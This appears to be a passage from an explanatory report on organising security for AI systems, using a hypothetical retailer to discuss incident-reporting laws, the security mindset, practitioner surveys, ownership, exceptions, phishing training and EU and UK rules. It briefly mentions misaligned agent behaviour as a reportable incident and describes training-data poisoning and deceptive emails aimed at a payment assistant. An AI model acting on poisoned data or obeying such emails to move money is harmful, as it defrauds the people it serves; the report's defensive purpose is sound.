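Australia's existing rule on reporting ransomware payments would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody paid a ransom. Under the same law, sharing information about other significant incidents is voluntary. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends considering mandatory reports of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour by agents, within a set time. The government has since said it will make reporting compulsory and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia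 to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties". The legislation is due in 2027.

The retailer doesn't build frontier models, so its most likely reporting duty concerns customers' personal data. Its response plan should name who decides whether to report, who takes over when that person is away, and which regulators and customers to contact. The NCSC suggests sharing the details more widely once the urgent notices are out, for example as a case study in MITRE's ATLAS, so that other teams can check their systems for the same weakness.

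## Organising responsibility and sustaining a security mindset

The retailer's response plan names someone to decide whether to report a breach, but its other safeguards also need people to maintain them by revoking old keys, closing exceptions that are no longer needed and asking why a new tool needs access to the ticket archive. These jobs are easy to neglect because nothing visibly breaks when nobody does them. Organisations usually respond by training staff to think more like attackers and by writing down who is responsible for what.

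### Asking how a system could fail

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer's address, and the friend was surprised that a company would post live ants. Schneier, a security specialist, noticed that the company would post them to any address he wrote on the card. Engineers normally think about how to make a thing work, but someone with what Schneier calls the security mindset also thinks about how to make it fail.

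MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why failures caused by an attacker need separate thought. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, and even a billion random inputs a second would practically never cause a failure. But an attacker who understands the program can look for a bad input directly.

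Yudkowsky then distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. In his example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read a file of passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may find a way to make it do so. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. This design doesn't assume that nobody can read the file, although the programmer should still protect it as a second line of defence.

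The retailer faces the same choice with its payment assistant. It can add a new email filter after each attack, which is ordinary paranoia, or it can take every account number from the supplier register, so that it no longer has to assume that emails are truthful. The register still has to be correct, but the retailer can control who edits it far more easily than it can control what strangers write.

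*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, suggests that this way of thinking matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own precautions. The builders of a simple website, by contrast, can look up standard precautions and use well-tested software. The retailer's order-lookup form belongs with the simple website, while an agent that reads strangers' emails and sends money is closer to the new system.

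### Can anyone teach it?

Several commenters on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers already think about failure. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study failures without an intelligent cause, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security staff study people who game the system. Cahalan added that accidents are often far more likely, so the engineer's advice may be more useful.

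A more serious objection is that the security mindset is a vague idea. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) found no common definition, although some employers say they want to hire people who have it. They interviewed 21 security professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset, and found three connected habits: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating whether the flaws matter. The interviewees also described drawbacks, including strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. Because all of them already claimed to have the mindset, the study can't show that people who have it build safer systems.

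Schneier and Yudkowsky both doubt that the security mindset is easy to teach. Schneier thinks expertise in a subject such as cryptography is much easier to teach. But he was interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after she gave only her last name.

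A reader's comment under Schneier's *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012) proposes a fair test of courses that teach this mindset. The test would give 20 students an exercise in thinking like an attacker and, a year later, compare the security of the systems they build with that of systems built by 20 students who didn't do the exercise. The commenter doubts that anyone would run the experiment or that it would find a difference.

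In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) asked 15 students to secure a text adventure game against cheats while thinking aloud. Only two had taken a security-related course. The students still considered threats and tried to design against them, but did so incompletely and inconsistently. The study didn't measure the effect of teaching, and it shows only what students do when prompted, because the instructions told them that players would try to cheat.

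In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015), Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos studied a class of 75 students who each wrote a program to control access to a file and then wrote attacks on everyone else's. The researchers ran each of 325 attacks against each of 61 working defences, for a total of 19,825 trials. Students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but good attackers didn't reliably write good defences. This is only a correlation from one assignment, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect a day of hacking games to make its engineers better designers.

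### What machine learning practitioners report

In 2020 most organisations had hardly begun to deal with attacks on machine learning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Only five had working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and none chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies, which is how attackers reached LiteLLM's users in 2026. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may have worried about these attacks without ranking them first.

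Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of machine learning security. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five cases, both involving autonomous vehicles, may have been accidents. One of the clearer cases came from inside the supply chain, where employees of a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, fearing that automation would replace them.

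The most common reason practitioners in the survey gave for ignoring poisoning, cited by 14 people, was that outsiders couldn't get at the training data. A designer who assumes breach would question that belief. The sabotaging labellers didn't need to break in, because they had been given access.

Newer studies are small. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for a machine learning background, but this finding is weak because only two of the 12 respondents had not worked in machine learning.

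*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) draws on earlier research to argue that awareness of the risks remains low and that even practitioners who know them struggle to assess their own systems. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some of the 15 people interviewed from industry thought that security measures weren't keeping up with the technology. None of this work is large enough to show whether practice has improved since 2022. It also mostly covers people's beliefs, which don't reliably indicate whether, for example, their company's gateway is configured well.

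### Why security falls between teams

Research habits explain part of the problem. Researchers share code, data and results so that others can check and reuse them, and they work quickly because most experiments fail. These habits suit research but can be dangerous once an experiment becomes a product. A notebook that someone wrote in an afternoon may contain a key that gives access to the whole ticket archive. If the notebook works well, the team may copy it, along with the key, into the monthly training job.

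Many practitioners also never studied security. According to Jensen and colleagues, American curriculum guidelines have included it since 2013, but students can still graduate with little exposure because courses are scarce and optional and have demanding prerequisites. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* makes a similar complaint about training in machine learning security.

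Lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to using known defences. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why their companies didn't use them. They found that staff lacked motivation and teaching materials from their employers, couldn't judge their own risk well enough to make decisions, and worked in organisations whose structure and goals favoured other things. A course would help staff judge risk but do little to change an organisation's structure or goals. Well-trained data scientists will still put launching features ahead of removing permissions if the retailer promotes people for the launches and not for the removals.

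Ownership is often unclear as well. A data scientist may know that the model learns from closed tickets but not who can edit them, while the security team knows who can edit them but not that the edits could change the model. Each may reasonably think the other has dealt with the risk. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts assumed popular machine learning libraries were already secure against attack, and that organisations tended to leave security to their service providers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes developers who leave security to the model, through ambiguous instructions in its prompt, or to users who can't fully assess the risk.

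### Practices that assign the work

#### Named owners

The simplest remedy is to name one person as the owner of each component on the map, with a deputy. The owner decides who may change the component, keeps its entry on the map correct and answers the phone when something goes wrong. The retailer might start with this list:

| Component | Owner | What the owner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket archive | Head of customer support | Who can edit old tickets, and which models have learned from them |
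| Model weights | Lead data scientist | Where each copy is, and which checkpoint to return to |
| Assistant's instructions and tools | Product manager | Why the assistant needs each permission |
| Gateway and its keys | Infrastructure engineer | What each key opens, and when it expires |

An owner's sensitive changes should still require two-person approval. When an owner leaves, the retailer should appoint a successor before closing their account. The assistant's instructions and tools need an owner as much as the weights do, because a developer can give the assistant a new permission in minutes without retraining.

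#### Design reviews

In a design review, people who didn't build a system examine its plan before it goes live. The programmer Emmett Shear, commenting on Schneier's essay, wrote that he couldn't build things and look for ways to exploit them on the same day. That is only one person's experience, but it is a good argument for having different people do the two jobs, or at least doing them on different days.

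The reviewer can apply Yudkowsky's distinction without special talent by asking what has to be true for the design to be safe, and what happens if it's false. For the support assistant, one such condition might be that staff really read the tickets that go into training. The team can then measure how long staff spend on each ticket, or limit what a poisoned model could do. The system also needs a review when it gains a tool, a data source or a more capable model, because each can change what an attacker could do.

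#### Exercises and incident reports

In an exercise, staff act out a compromise. The retailer could give a trusted employee a labelling contractor's account for a day and ask them to get as close to the refund system as they can. The organisers would record what the employee reached, whether anyone noticed and, if so, how long that took. If the employee reaches something the map shows as out of reach, the map contains an error.

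After a real incident, a blameless report explains what people knew at the time and why their actions seemed reasonable, without punishing honest mistakes. In the LiteLLM case, blaming the person who published the master key would miss the more useful question of why nobody checked that the key had stopped working. But deliberate sabotage, like that of the labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, calls for a disciplinary process as well as a report.

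Managers can encourage reporting by thanking people quickly and telling them what changed as a result. A small reward for a useful report may help, but a bonus for a quarter without incidents will probably do harm, because it pays people not to report them.

#### Publishing system details

Research staff will want to publish, and the retailer doesn't need to stop them. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, open design, is that protection shouldn't depend on keeping the mechanism secret. An article explaining that payments use only registered accounts helps attackers very little if the rule is sound.

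Readers seldom need the details that make an attack easier, such as internal addresses, exact software versions, fraud alarm thresholds and the names of staff who can approve payments. Knowing who worked on the wallets helped the attackers at Binance choose their next target. Under a workable rule, staff can publish methods and results freely, but someone from security checks configuration files, screenshots and logs before they are published. The rule should set a deadline for that check, such as two working days, or people will find ways around it.

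#### Exceptions that end

Every organisation sometimes relaxes a rule, as LiteLLM did with its release approvals in October. An exception is less likely to outlast its purpose if somebody has to approve it and software ends it automatically. The retailer's record might look like this:

```
rule:       two people approve each export of weights
exception:  on-call engineer may export alone
reason:     second approver is travelling
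limit:      August weights only, to the evaluation zone
approver:   head of security
ends:       14 August, 18:00, automatically
```

The person who approves an exception shouldn't be the one who requested it or someone whose deadline depends on it. The approver should also see every other open exception before agreeing, because two exceptions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one might let an engineer export model weights without a second person, while another lets them send large files out of the network.

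### Do training and these practices work?

The best evidence concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal a password or install malware. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to groups and ran ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on a link saw an error page if they were in the control group, or one of several kinds of training if they were in another group.

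On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link about updating an Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

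People spent a minute or less on the training page in about three-quarters of cases, and a third closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The effect looks even smaller from an attacker's side. Suppose 20 of the retailer's staff receive a phishing email and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 82%. A network in which one click can cause serious harm therefore stays nearly as exposed.

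This study is a good reason to doubt a company that offers completed courses as proof of its security. It doesn't show that all security training fails. It measured clicks by hospital employees, not the quality of engineers' designs, and a course on threat modelling teaches a task that people have time to think about.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who received training after clicking on a phishing email didn't become more resistant and may have become more susceptible. But when the company gave people a button for reporting suspicious emails, they collectively detected new campaigns quickly and kept reporting throughout the study. A single report can protect everyone, so reporting doesn't depend on nearly every employee noticing the attack, as prevention by training does.

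However, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in the better-led ones. She attributed this to staff there feeling freer to report mistakes. If the retailer introduces blameless reports and the number of reported incidents doubles, that may be a success. Measures that don't depend on willingness to report, such as the time between an event and the first warning, are easier to interpret.

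There is evidence that a simple request helps code reviewers find vulnerabilities. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review code that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find it. Giving them a checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. The finding fits what Jensen and colleagues saw in students who knew that cheats were coming. Many people can reason about an attacker but don't do so until someone asks. However, a short online task can't show whether the effect lasts once the request has become routine.

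Kumar and colleagues cite older results for a programme of such practices. In 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, pairing security experts with developers. It turned what it learned into the Security Development Lifecycle, which includes design reviews and testing. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. Microsoft changed much else between those versions, and the number of vulnerabilities reported also depends on how hard outsiders looked for them, so it is unknown how much of the drop the programme caused.

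Exercises have the least evidence behind them. Kakkad and colleagues built two hacking challenges, including one in which players poison a chatbot's training data, and found that the challenges interested students, but didn't test whether the students later built safer systems. The stronger reason to run exercises is that they can reveal problems such as an untested backup or an alarm that nobody receives, which is useful even if they don't change how people think.

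### Safer defaults

A safer default protects people who haven't had the training or have forgotten it. Krebs (2018), in *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing*, reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the company began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. The keys respond only to the genuine website, so a deceived employee can't hand over a working login to a false one. The figure comes from Google and there was no control group, but the way the keys work explains why they could be much more effective than training. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend putting more effort into technical protections.

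Default protections help because developers don't always remember to add their own. Suppose ten teams at a company build agents, and each remembers to isolate its agent 90% of the time. If the teams act independently, the chance that all ten agents run in isolation is about 35%. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* argues for ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, because securing agents now takes more expertise than typical developers have. Asking developers to turn on protections themselves works poorly, as the low uptake of Dependabot's optional waiting period showed.

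Defaults also have weaknesses. If every team uses the same sandbox, one flaw in it exposes all of them. A bad default, such as the LiteLLM setting that treated every visitor as an administrator, affects every team that keeps it. People still have to decide whether an assistant should be able to send money at all. For a retailer with a limited budget, the evidence favours spending first on defaults for everyone, then on training the few people who choose those defaults and review new designs.

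### What the British and European rules require

#### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The Code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. "Shall" marks what an organisation must do to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code addresses developers, operators (who deploy systems) and data custodians (who control data permissions and how data is used). A company can hold several of these roles. The retailer is an operator of its assistant, a developer when it fine-tunes the model and a custodian of its tickets.

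Several provisions correspond closely to the practices above. Organisations that follow the Code must:

- include AI security in staff training, and fit the training to each person's role;
- assess threats, including attacks specific to AI such as poisoning, and review the assessment when the system changes;
- keep an inventory of their AI assets and how they depend on each other;
- record how they designed the system and how they will maintain it;
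- test systems before release, and prepare plans for incidents and recovery.

An organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured outside component must be able to justify the decision, much like granting an exception and writing down the reason. The Code covers a system that academics build for research only if somebody puts it to use.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles. The standard is voluntary too, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

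#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Their providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties, so a designer who also plans for a dishonest employee goes further than it explicitly requires. Under the Act, providers of these systems also need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Organisations that deploy the systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

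These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The retailer's support and payment assistants would probably fall outside both groups, but a tool that ranked job applicants for posts in the EU would be high-risk.

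Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had security duties for longer. Since 2 August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to test them against attacks and adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Like the reporting duty, these duties became enforceable a year later. A retailer that only queries such a model does not automatically take on any of them.

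### When compliance replaces judgement

Rules like these can lead a company to produce documents instead of safer systems. For example, a team could meet the duty to assess threats by copying last year's threat model and changing the date. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, one participant complained that current ISO standards don't address threats specific to AI. The interviews also described companies that couldn't assure clients of their own security because they had no assurance about their vendors' security. The ETSI standard partly addresses the first problem by naming attacks such as poisoning, but it can't solve the second, because a vendor's statement that it complies doesn't prove that it does.

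There is still a good argument for compulsory rules. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced a circumvention or thought one likely, while size made no significant difference. Companies that have not had such an incident therefore tend to do less, and a legal duty can make them act before one happens. It also gives security engineers an answer when a manager asks why a launch has to wait.

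An auditor can make box-ticking harder by asking for evidence of results as well as documents. The auditor could ask which permission the last design review removed, or pick an exception that ended last month and check that the access has been revoked. To check training, the auditor could ask a dataset's owner what an attacker with the owner's account could change. If the owner can trace the answer on the map, that is better evidence that they understand the system than a certificate of attendance.
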